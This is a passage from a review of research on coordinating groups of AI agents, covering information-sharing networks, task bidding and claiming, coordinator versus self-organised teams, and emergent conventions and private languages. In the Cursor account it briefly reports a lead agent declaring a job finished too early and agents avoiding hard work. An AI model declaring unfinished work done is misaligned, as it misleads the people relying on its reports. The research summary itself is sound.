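Sparse networks did better when agents copied the best solution they saw, as in Lazer and Friedman's work, but dense networks did better when agents copied the most common one. Copying the most common solution made good but rare solutions spread gradually, which left time for exploration even in a dense network. On hard problems, agents that took the most common of just three solutions did best. On easy problems with a single optimum, every method eventually found it, and copying the best solution was fastest.

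What the agents exchange matters too. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated 16 agents searching a hilly landscape of solutions, each with a skill that let it see certain solutions beyond its immediate surroundings. An agent could copy its best neighbour's position or collaborate by asking what its neighbours' skills revealed from its own position.

Agents that only copied did better when connected in a line than in a fully connected group, while agents that only collaborated did better when fully connected, because each could draw on more skills while keeping its own position. Copying also had a drawback in both networks. In the fully connected group, it raised the average agent's result, but the best solution found was worse than the best found by the same number of agents working alone. Groups that collaborated first and copied later got the benefits of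 both. One round of collaboration out of ten was enough for the fully connected group to beat the line.

Experiments with people have also produced conflicting results. Barkoczi and Galesic discuss a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts in which well-connected groups found better solutions. They suggest that the participants tended to copy popular choices. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a data science competition in which groups with less efficient networks did better in every trial.

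### Innovation among learning agents

The agents in these simulations follow simple fixed rules. Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022), in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, tested whether network structure matters in the same way for agents that learn by reinforcement. Each of the ten agents in a group played its own copy of WordCraft, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones, such as earth and water to make mud. Later inventions earn more reward. After a game, an agent could send random samples of its experience to its neighbours, which trained on them along with their own.

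The study compared four networks. In the fully connected network, every agent shared with all the others. In the ring, each agent shared with two neighbours. The small-world network had mostly local links and a few long ones. In the dynamic network, agents worked in pairs, and occasionally one agent visited another pair for ten games.

The agents faced three tasks. The first had a single path of inventions, each leading to the next. In the second, two paths each offered steadily rising rewards, but the best result came from leaving both early and combining their products. In the third, only one of ten paths led to the highest reward. The table shows the percentage of 20 trials in which at least one agent found the best solution.

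| Network | Single path | Two paths that merge | Best of ten paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Fully connected | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Small world | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Dynamic | 100 | 65 or 75 | 60 |

Nisioti and colleagues give both figures for the dynamic network on merging paths. With either figure, its lead over silent agents is not statistically significant, and the researchers had tuned the visits for that task. The result on ten paths is stronger because the dynamic network significantly outperformed every other network there with the same settings.

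Fully connected networks failed completely on both hard tasks. In the merging-paths task, the agents shared their early successes on one of the tempting paths and all followed it. Fully connected networks didn't improve with size, even at 50 agents, whereas the sparser networks did.

Even on the single path, where dense sharing should have helped, the fully connected group took the longest on average to succeed (about 311,000 training steps, compared with 236,000 for silent agents), though this difference wasn't significant. Its agents had the most varied individual memories, but the group's combined memory was the least varied because so much of it was duplicated. The agents also changed their behaviour most often. Nisioti and colleagues suspect that the constant flow of other agents' experience made learning unstable and cancelled out the benefit of the extra data.

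In Nisioti and colleagues' experiments, every group that shared experiences did worse when agents favoured sharing the experiences they could learn most from themselves than when they shared random samples. This seems to conflict with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that agents gain most from their peers' surprising experiences. The two systems differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that Nisioti's agents also trained on received experiences according to the sender's priorities, which may not match the receiver's. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that receivers could recalculate the priorities for themselves.

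### How many neighbours, and how often to mix

When a group needs one common model and its members have similar data, they should combine what they learn quickly. If each agent shares with only one or two partners at a time and keeps changing them, information can spread almost as fast as if all the agents were connected to each other, with far fewer messages. Dense sharing also makes sense when time is short, when the problem has one clear optimum, or when agents offer each other skills instead of finished solutions.

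For problems with many tempting partial solutions, the evidence favours small subgroups with occasional contact between them. Nisioti and colleagues also tried a network in which all ten agents alternated between working alone and sharing with everyone. Of the schedules they tested, 100 games alone followed by 10 games of sharing worked best on both hard tasks. Full connection is therefore less harmful if it is brief and follows a long period of independent search. This schedule requires the agents to keep a common clock, whereas pairs can arrange visits locally.

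The best pattern of visits depended on the task. In the merging-paths task, frequent short visits mixed the group too quickly and led it to the inferior solutions, while long visits worked well because they left most of the pairs undisturbed. In the ten-paths task, frequent short visits were best because the agents had more to explore and needed to learn sooner which paths were poor.

How much agents share in each exchange also matters. In a separate test, 20 agents played a small grid game in which an easy route earned 2 points and a harder one earned 5. The fully connected group did well when agents shared up to six experiences after every game, but often missed the better route when they shared 36 at a time. The dynamic network instead failed occasionally when its agents shared very little. *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance* reports a similar result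 from simulations, in which agents that copied only part of a solution kept more variety, especially in fully connected groups.

These recommendations are hard for an agent to apply because it usually can't tell in advance whether a task has dead ends that look promising. Everyone's score can rise early whether the group is heading for the best solution or a poor one. The agent could reduce its contacts when the solutions around it become less varied, but none of these experiments tested such a rule. Choosing collaborators by similarity, as DeLAMA does, may keep different clusters of agents apart, but it could also limit each agent mainly to information from similar peers. Nisioti and colleagues leave networks that adapt to the task for future work.

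## Dividing the work, and whether a coordinator would do better

When agents all search for the same solution, some duplication helps because it preserves different ideas. When a job has many separate parts, duplication is mostly waste, and some parts may be left undone because no agent takes them on. A coordinator can prevent both problems by assigning the parts. Without one, agents can bid for tasks, claim them from a shared list, or all follow the same rule for reacting to what they see nearby.

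### Announcing a task and choosing among bids

In the contract net, which Reid Smith described in 1980, any agent with a task to pass on runs a small competition for it:

1. The agent announces the task and a deadline for offers.
2. Agents that could do the task reply with offers, such as how long they would take.
3. The announcing agent accepts one offer and rejects the rest.
4. The winner does the task and reports the result.

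The announcing agent manages only that task. The winner can split the task and announce the pieces in the same way, so contracts can spread through a group with no central authority.

Suppose agent A needs a dataset cleaned. B replies after 1 second and offers to do it in 40 minutes, C replies after 3 seconds and offers 25 minutes, and D replies after 10 seconds and offers 15 minutes. If A takes the first valid offer, B gets the task. If A waits five seconds, C gets it. If A waits for everyone, D gets it and finishes about 25 minutes sooner than B would have. But if D has crashed, A waits until the reply deadline and gets no better offer than C's.

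Even honest bids don't guarantee the best division. Suppose A announces two tasks in turn, and B and C each bid the time at which they would finish. The first task would take B 2 hours and C 3 hours, so B wins it. The second would take B 2 hours and C 8 hours. B has to finish the first task before starting the second, so it bids 4 hours and wins again. The work takes 4 hours while C does nothing, although giving C the first task and B the second would have taken only 3. A could announce both tasks together and compare the combinations, but with more tasks and agents there are soon too many to compare easily. Ten tasks can be divided among five agents in 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, ways.

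*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) adapts the contract net for personal assistants that belong to different people. Gateways check the sender and format of each message before passing it on. The system has three acceptance policies much like A's three options, though the definitions of the two quicker ones vary within the paper. With 12 agents making offers, the system ran under the strictest policy for 12 hours and 806 rounds without slowing down, with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds.

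Those agents were simple scripts, not language models, which usually need seconds to write an offer. In the short tests of the strictest policy, no agent accepted an offer. The experiments therefore show that the messages get through, but not that the right agents win the tasks. A language model's offer is also only a guess about its own abilities, and the protocol doesn't correct overconfident agents.

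Agents that reason alike may not need to bid. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), copies of the same language model exchanged rankings of the available goals. Each copy then decided separately which of them should get each contested goal. Over 8,511 conflicts, copies of five of the seven models tested agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time, and copies of Gemma 4 12B agreed 99.0% of the time. This probably works because the copies apply the same reasoning to the same information, so it may not work in a group of different models.

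### Claiming tasks in a shared workspace

Agents can divide work using a shared list, without making offers. Each agent marks a task as taken and starts it. To stop two agents from taking the same task at once, programmers use a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time. In early 2026, two companies reported opposite experiences with this method.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The group had no coordinator. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and repeated a cycle:

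1. It chose a task, usually the next obvious problem, and claimed it by adding a small file named after the task to a shared folder.
2. If another agent had claimed the task first, the version-control system Git rejected the new claim, and the agent chose something else.
3. It did the work, merged in the other agents' changes and uploaded the result.
4. It deleted its claim, and a fresh session began.

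Over two weeks, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three kinds of processor. It passes 99% of most test suites, but the programs it produces run slowly.

Claiming worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was in effect a single test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini divided the task for them by writing a program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. Any failure could then be traced to the files in that selection, so agents with different selections found different bugs. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such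 as removing duplicate code. Nobody assigned the everyday tasks, but a person had done much of the work of making them separable.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes a failed attempt at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, to have equal agents divide work through a single file. The agents claimed tasks and reported progress in the file, and each had to lock it before making changes. They held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents completed only as much work as two or three.

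For example, suppose each task takes an agent 10 minutes of work plus 5 minutes holding the lock. One agent alone finishes 4 tasks an hour. The lock allows at most 12 tasks an hour, so a group of any size can finish at most three times as many tasks as one agent.

Lin then replaced the lock with a check that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

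Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes several attempts at a hierarchy. One version moved only as fast as its slowest worker. In another, a single lead agent had to plan, delegate, review and merge, and it sometimes stopped working or declared the job finished too early. In the final design, a root planner divides the job and can hand whole areas to sub-planners. Workers carry out tasks without talking to each other and send a written report on each task to the planner that requested it.

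This group spent a week building a web browser and saved up to about 1,000 changes an hour. Lin originally included an agent that checked and merged every change, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The final hierarchy assigns work from the top without sending every result through one agent.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A forgotten lock would have blocked only one task at Anthropic, but it blocked the whole group at Cursor. Anthropic's agents could also take separate tasks from the failing tests, while Cursor's had to work out what a browser needed next. When Anthropic's agents reached the kernel and ran out of separate tasks, they got stuck too, and Carlini did by hand roughly what Cursor's planners do. Neither company tried the other's design on its own project, and they used different models, so it's unclear which difference mattered most.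 Both companies also sell the kind of product they were testing.

Planners can duplicate work as well. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that planners with no information about each other sometimes built the same component in different ways. In July 2026, Lin compared an older version of the hierarchy with a new one by having each rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. With Grok 4.5, the old version had more than 70,000 editing conflicts in about two hours, and the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Across four combinations of models, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite after four hours, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%.

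Both versions had planners, so the improvement came from something else. In the new version, planners record design decisions in shared documents, a neutral agent settles conflicting edits, and the agents maintain a guide for newcomers. Cursor also rebuilt its version-control system and added more review, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

A controlled experiment shows more directly what claiming can cost. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave groups of one to five identical agents twenty small programming tasks. In some sets nearly all the tasks were independent, and in others most had to follow one another. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up for *n* agents when a share *p* of the work can run in parallel:

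speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

With five agents, the maximum speed-up is about 3.6 if 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 if half can, and 1.2 if only 20% can. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median speed-up was 1.36. When the agents chose their own tasks, it was 0.88, so a typical group was slower than one agent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents that chose their own tasks, because the time the researchers took to divide the work wasn't counted. Mieczkowski and colleagues also expected a slow agent to delay the group more under fixed assignments, since no other agent takes over its tasks.

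Agents can also share the planning. In LATTE, the system described in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), the agents together draw a diagram of the tasks and the order in which they must be done. They claim tasks from it and revise it as they learn more. The team doesn't depend on one planner, and each agent can see which tasks are ready to start.

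### Following one local rule

Some jobs don't need an explicit division. Suppose 100 agents each hold a private list of numbers, and the group needs the largest number overall. Each agent sends its own largest number to its neighbours. Whenever an agent receives a number larger than any it has seen, it remembers that number and passes it on. The answer eventually reaches every agent, although no agent has a plan or sees all the lists.

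It's much harder to write such a rule for tasks that involve language and changing evidence. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, trained a language model to act as the rule, and every agent in the group uses the same trained model. In each round, the model receives:

- the task and the agent's private evidence
- an action suggested by that evidence
- signals from neighbours, marked with how new they are, how much support and conflict they carry, and how soon they expire
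- the agent's current commitment, meaning the conclusion it is acting on, if it has one
- how much of its budget remains

The model returns an action, an optional message to neighbours and an optional change of commitment. It receives no information about the other agents' names, the size of the group or what is happening beyond its neighbours. For example, if a neighbour sends evidence against the agent's conclusion, the agent can drop its commitment and pass the conflict on. Old signals expire, so outdated conclusions gradually disappear from the group.

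Zou and colleagues first trained the model to imitate decisions by GPT-4o, which saw one agent's view at a time. They then trained it to make the same decision when an agent's neighbours were shuffled and relabelled, and to predict the signals around the agent and the agent's own commitment after the next round. In tests where late evidence contradicted an earlier conclusion, groups with the full training recovered 88.5% of the time, against 80.0% for groups trained only to imitate.

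One of the main benchmarks, Silo-Bench, splits a task's information among agents that can each contact only a few others. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waggle | 86.3 | 79.0 | 58.2 |
| Small model imitating recorded attempts | 79.0 | 69.0 | 43.7 |
| Hand-written local rule | 77.6 | 69.7 | 15.0 |
| Ordinary messages, no lasting signals | 74.7 | 67.0 | 14.3 |
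| No communication | 10.7 | 9.8 | 11.7 |

A learned rule does modestly better than a hand-written one in small groups and much better at 64 agents, where the hand-written rule does little better than no communication. When Waggle ran with 128 agents without further training, its success rate was 82.9% of its rate with 64. Each agent sent about eight messages whether the group had 16 members or 64. Performance still fell considerably as the group grew, and on the hardest tasks, groups of 64 succeeded only 17.1% of the time.

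These agents also depend on a good deal of central preparation. One training process produced the rule they all follow, and fixed software delivers the signals and blocks invalid actions. Zou and colleagues also compared Waggle with systems that design a communication structure for each task, and most of these solved fewer than 26% of tasks at every group size. But those systems kept their own ways of passing information, so the result doesn't show that a local rule would beat a coordinator under equal conditions.

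### Letting agents choose their own roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compares a coordinator with self-organisation more directly. Dochkina reports more than 25,000 runs with eight language models and eight ways of organising a group, but gives detailed results for only four of these:

- Coordinator: one agent assigns every role, and the others then work in parallel.
- Sequential: agents act one at a time in a fixed order, and each sees the finished work of those before it. It then chooses its own role or stays out.
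- Broadcast: agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make their final choices all at once.
- Shared: agents see which roles the group took in earlier tasks, then choose all at once.

The tasks were artificial business problems at four levels of difficulty. The easiest had three to five steps in one field, such as a security review. Level 3 tasks had 10 to 20 steps across several fields, with some steps depending on others. Level 4 tasks also involved conflicting interests, such as those of a company's lawyers and its finance chief. A separate language model gave each answer 1 to 4 points on each of four criteria: accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The quality score is the total divided by 16.

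| Agents and model | Tasks | Coordinator | Sequential | Broadcast | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, GPT-4.1-mini | Levels 3 and 4 | 0.640 | 0.724 | 0.510 | 0.503 |
| 16, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Level 3 | 0.767 | 0.875 | – | – |
| 16, DeepSeek v3.2 | Level 3 | 0.738 | 0.829 | – | – |
| 16, GLM-5 | Level 3 | 0.713 | 0.800 | – | – |

Sequential beat Coordinator by 14% with Claude, which is the paper's headline figure, and by about 12% with the other two models in groups of 16. Sequential isn't fully self-organised, because the designers fix the order. The two methods with no fixed order were tested only once, and both did clearly worse than the coordinator.

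In Sequential, unlike in Coordinator, agents choose their own roles and see finished work before they start. Seeing finished work may matter more, since agents in the Shared groups also chose their own roles and had the worst results. One could check this by having a coordinator assign roles to agents that then work in sequence, but Dochkina reports no such test.

Dochkina also says that groups grew from 4 to 256 agents without losing quality. This claim combines two experiments, both with GPT-4.1-mini. Groups of up to 64 had fixed roles, so they provide little evidence about self-organisation. Groups of 64 to 256 chose their own roles but were tested only on the easiest tasks, where the average score was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256. About 45% of the agents in the largest groups did nothing, which is unsurprising when a task has at most five steps. Dochkina describes the growth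 in cost as less than proportional, but also reports that a fourfold increase from 64 to 256 agents multiplied the cost by 4.6.

Groups of eight agents used 5,006 different role names across the experiments, and hardly any agent settled into a lasting position. This shows flexibility in naming, but agents with different titles may do much the same work.

Agents in the Sequential groups could also abstain if they decided they had nothing to add. Claude agents abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%. Dochkina treats voluntary abstention as a sign of a capable group because the groups that practised it scored higher, but those were the Sequential groups, which had other advantages.

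Letting agents organise themselves freely sometimes made the results worse with a weaker model. In groups of eight, Claude scored 0.594 with this freedom and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with freedom and 0.574 with fixed roles. Dochkina concludes that models below a certain ability need a fixed structure. But GLM-5 gained 12% from the Sequential method, and GPT-4.1-mini gained about as much. The worse result comes from one model given complete freedom, so it doesn't show that weaker models need a coordinator.

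All the scores come from language models, which may favour long or confident answers. Dochkina also doesn't compare the groups with a single agent, so the results can't show whether the tasks needed a group.

### What groups achieve on an equal budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the study in which Kim and colleagues held computation equal, does include single agents. In its coordinated groups, a coordinator splits up the task, checks the answers and combines them, over several rounds if necessary. In its peer groups, all the agents discuss the task and settle on an answer together. The table shows how much better or worse each kind of group did than a single agent.

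| Task | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Research on the web | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing faults in software | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The type of task mattered far more than whether the group had a coordinator. Across all six benchmarks, coordinated groups succeeded 46.3% of the time, peer groups 47.7% and single agents 46.6%.

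Financial analysis suited groups because different agents could study the news, company filings and business operations separately. The Minecraft tasks contained little work that could be divided. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although any of them could immediately see the inventory and look up the recipe. Each message about dividing the work used part of a fixed budget, leaving less for the task.

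Peer groups seem to let errors grow more than coordinated ones do. Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work separately, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 for groups with a coordinator, where a single agent counts as 1. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more answers were wrong. Single agents already failed more than half the time, so separate agents couldn't have failed 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the share of tasks that groups failed, a more direct measure, at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Error amplification alone did not predict performance once they took other features of the groups into account.

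Groups also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues estimated that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent's success rate passed about 45%. This threshold is rough, because the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant under a stricter analysis. The study used models from 2025, and stronger models will pass 45% alone on more tasks.

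### Whether the two studies conflict

Dochkina's study seems to show that groups do better without a coordinator, and Kim and colleagues' that a coordinator keeps errors from spreading. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies mean different things by "coordinator". Dochkina's coordinator assigns roles once and never checks the results, so it is easier to outperform than Kim and colleagues' coordinator, which also catches mistakes in what the other agents produce.

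The peer groups differ too. Kim and colleagues' peers talk in rounds and don't take turns in a fixed order, so their study didn't test Dochkina's best method. Kim and colleagues measured success on benchmark tasks, whereas Dochkina had another model rate written answers, so a 14% gain on one scale can't be compared with a 14% gain on the other.

The two studies' results mostly agree where their designs overlap. In both, agents did badly when they couldn't see what the others were doing on the current task. Neither found that groups with the most freedom or the most control always did best.

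The two studies do seem to disagree about group size. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents and found that the number of reasoning turns grew faster than the group. They estimate that a group of ten would need about 157 turns, compared with 7 for a single agent, and warn that in groups of more than three or four, each agent has too little of the budget left for reasoning. Dochkina's groups of 256 avoided this problem, but their budget grew with the number of agents, and nearly half the agents stayed idle. Extra agents do harm when everyone shares a fixed budget, but they may do little harm if they can sit out an easy task without reducing what the others can use.

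The direct disagreement is therefore small. The Sequential method still needs to be tested on Kim and colleagues' benchmarks against a coordinator that checks results, with equal budgets for both.

### When each structure is the better choice

A single agent is usually better when each step depends on the one before, or when it already succeeds about half the time. In these cases, using more agents mostly increases the number of messages they exchange.

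A coordinator is worth the overhead when a job can be split but nobody has split it yet, and when the parts have to fit together. Cursor's browser and the financial analyses were both jobs like this. Designers may not need to appoint a coordinator, since coordinators emerged by themselves in the large unsupervised group of July 2026. Whoever takes the role should check results as well as assign tasks, but sending every result through one agent creates a queue in a large group.

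Dividing the roles can also save money. In Cursor's SQLite test, a run with an expensive model as planner and a cheaper one for the workers cost $1,339, while a run that used GPT-5.5 throughout cost $10,565. Lin reports that the quality was similar. This may not hold for every task, because in Kim and colleagues' web research tests, coordinated groups did better with strong workers under a weak coordinator than the other way round. Cheap workers probably do best when the planner's instructions are very detailed and automatic tests catch mistakes.

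Claiming tasks from a shared list suits a job with many independent parts and a quick, reliable way to test each one. It works better with a separate lock for each task and a rule for releasing the claims of agents that crash. If agents keep choosing the easy tasks, the group needs some way to assign the hard ones.

Working in a fixed order suits a small group whose later members need to see what the earlier ones did, but it is slow. If 16 agents work one after another for two minutes each, they take 32 minutes. They would take about 4 minutes if a coordinator planned for two minutes and the rest then worked in parallel.

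Bidding makes most sense when agents differ in skill or workload and have the best information about those differences. The tasks should also be long enough to justify waiting for bids. This is the least tested recommendation for language-model agents, because the bidders in LLM-X were scripts.

A local rule suits a large group of interchangeable agents that can each contact only a few others, if similar tasks come up often enough to justify the training. Because no agent has a special position, the group can lose any one of them without choosing a replacement. For a task that comes up only once, training the rule would probably take longer than planning the work.

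## Agreeing on conventions and a language

Agents can use what they send each other only if they interpret it the same way. For example, a request for a tool by its exact name fails if the tool's owner uses a different name. Designers can set a common format in advance as a protocol, or a format can spread among the agents as they work, as the answer format did in SAPO. A format that spreads this way is a convention, which agents follow because the others do.

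### What a protocol settles

A protocol specifies what a message may contain, how to lay out the contents, and when to send or acknowledge it. Software agents used protocols long before language models existed. KQML, from the early 1990s, labelled messages with operations such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor, FIPA ACL, gave each message separate fields for the sender, the receiver and the content.

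Two of the best-known current protocols are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. In MCP, each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. In A2A, each agent publishes a "card" with its name, network address and skills. A2A messages can carry text, files or structured data, and standard labels show whether a task is in progress, finished or failed.

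*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* compares nine protocols. The protocols that connect agents to each other all allow different kinds of content in one message and keep track of a conversation over several messages. Few let agents find each other without a central service. Most offer a choice of ready-made formats, and two let agents negotiate a format while running.

These standards mostly leave agents to work out what messages mean. If one agent asks another to "clean the customer file", the protocol can ensure that the request arrives with a sender and a task number, but not that both agents mean the same thing by "clean". The first may want only duplicates removed, while the second also deletes incomplete records. Similarly, an agent's card can list tax law as a skill even if no one has tested the agent on it.

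A stricter format would remove some of this ambiguity but make communication less flexible. The designers of Agora, one of the nine protocols, argue that no protocol can maximise versatility, efficiency and ease of adoption at once. A form with ten fixed fields takes little computation to process but has no room for an unexpected request. Free text can express anything, but a language model has to read every message. Agents can avoid both problems by negotiating a new format for each kind of job, but then every newcomer must be able to negotiate too.

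### The naming game

Researchers study how conventions grow with the naming game, in which agents try to call something by the same name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of language-model agents play it as follows:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a list, without seeing the other's choice. The names are single letters, and the software shuffles the list every time.
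3. Both agents see what the other chose. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't.
4. Each agent adds the result to its memory, which holds its last five games.
5. The software picks another pair.

The agents were not told how large the group was, or even that they were in one. Each pair earned points for matching, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

Each group of 24 agents came to use a single letter out of ten, although two agents choosing at random would match only one time in ten. Three of the four models tested reached agreement by about round 15, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed in about the same number of rounds, though a round contains more games in a larger group. Groups also agreed when agents could choose from all 26 letters.

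The agents' reactions to a single game don't explain this, but their longer memory probably does. In a test with two names, Q and M, agents kept a name that had just matched 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. But if one agent plays Q, the other plays M and both switch, the group has as many players of each name as before. An agent that remembers meeting M in four of its last five games has good reason to expect it again, so a name that gets ahead by chance tends to gain more followers.

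### Biases that appear only in the group

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even though all the letters were equally good, and the favourites differed between models. This was partly because agents preferred some letters from the start. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents with empty memories overwhelmingly chose A, and their groups always settled on it.

Groups also settled on some letters more often than others even when their members showed no significant preference in their first choices. This happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 on a ten-letter list without A.

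Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens with Llama 3.1 and the names Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game and 48.7% in their second, neither of which differs significantly from half. In the third game, the figure rose to 56.3%. By then, an agent could have two mismatches in its memory:

| First game | Second game | Choice in the third game |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, met Q | Played Q, met M | M 84.8%, Q 15.2% |
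| Played Q, met M | Played M, met Q | M 54.9%, Q 45.1% |

The two histories are the same except that M and Q are swapped, so an agent with no bias toward either that chose M 84.8% of the time after the first would choose Q just as often after the second. Llama 3.1 chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Its preference for M appeared only once it had a mixed record. Each extra choice of M then added M to another agent's memory, and the imbalance grew.

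A developer who tested one agent at a time, with an empty memory, would not find this bias. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test alignment in groups as well. But their experiments used meaningless letters, and they leave conventions about gender, race and other sensitive matters for future work.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group agreed on a convention, it normally kept it. Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always played the other name. The whole group switched if there were enough committed agents; otherwise it went on using a mixture of names.

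The number of committed agents needed to make a group switch names depended on the model and on which name the group was using. Names that groups tended to favour anyway were harder to replace. The share needed ranged from 2% of a Llama 3 group (one agent in 48) to 67% of a Llama 2 group (16 of 24), though Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured name without any committed agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

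The gap between 2% and 67% probably exaggerates the difference between the models. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three games rather than five, so a few games with a committed agent could fill a larger share of their memory. Short memories also make every convention in these experiments easier to overturn than a real one might be, because an agent that remembers five games can't tell whether the group has used a name five times or a thousand.

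### Following the majority in groups of up to 1,000

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options. The study used ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. *Science Advances* published it in 2026, and Öz (2026) reported on it that August in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

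The agents started evenly divided. The software then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, earned no reward and had no instruction to agree.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of a group by *m*, the number of agents that support the first option minus the number that support the second, divided by the size of the group. If 60 agents out of 100 support the first option, *m* is (60 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.2. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chance that an agent chose the first option closely followed the formula

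P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. The table shows the formula's output for two sizes of majority.

| β | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Chance of joining a 90% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 83% |
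| 2 | 69% | 96% |
| 4 | 83% | 99.8% |

When β is 1, a 60% majority attracts about 60% of the agents that choose again, so it doesn't grow. When β is above 1, it attracts more than 60% and grows. When β is below 1, any majority tends to shrink towards an even split. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet line up with each other.

Full agreement needs a larger β, especially in a large group. When β is 2, the majority levels off at about 98%. That leaves one dissenter on average in a group of 50, which will soon become unanimous by chance, but about 20 in a group of 1,000, who are extremely unlikely to all switch at once. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that for *N* agents to agree fully within a reasonable time, β must exceed roughly ½ ln(*N*), which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

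The required value of β rises with group size, but with most models the actual value fell as the group grew. The group size at which the two values meet is the model's limit.

| Model | Largest group likely to agree fully |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 |

In one simulation, 150 Llama 3 agents failed to agree, so the software split them into groups according to their choices and let each group try again. This continued until the groups were small enough to agree, one of them with 25 members. There is less evidence for the largest groups, because De Marzo and colleagues timed only one run with 1,000 agents, using GPT-4 Turbo, and estimated Claude's limit from its majority force.

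It is unclear why β falls in larger groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements and found that agents always followed a three-to-one majority, however long the list. They had trouble only with narrow majorities in long lists, so the limit may come from how well they read the list. But De Marzo and colleagues found that the models did simple counting about equally well at any length, and they attribute the limit to the social setting of the task. A test would be to give agents a tally, such as "510 for k, 489 for z", instead of the list. If the limit disappeared, reading would be the likely cause.

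This setup is less decentralised than the naming game, where an agent sees only its partner's choice. If 1,000 agents each choose ten times and read 999 entries each time, they read about 10 million entries. The formula also depended on the options being meaningless. It failed when De Marzo and colleagues called them "yes" and "no", because the models strongly preferred "yes".

De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. De Marzo also warned that agents that behave well individually could settle on a harmful choice simply by conforming. The experiment had no right answer, so it couldn't measure how often that would happen.

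### From plain English to a private code

In both experiments, the agents chose from names the researchers supplied, but agents can also invent their own. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying when they do. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Edinburgh led the project, with funding from Schmidt Sciences.

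In GlossoGen's main task, an alien called a Veyru falls ill. One agent is with the patient and can see its symptoms, while another plays a distant doctor who knows how to treat it. Neither can save the patient alone, and it gets worse the longer they take to communicate. The agents repeat the task over many rounds. They also developed codes in a game called Spot the Differences.

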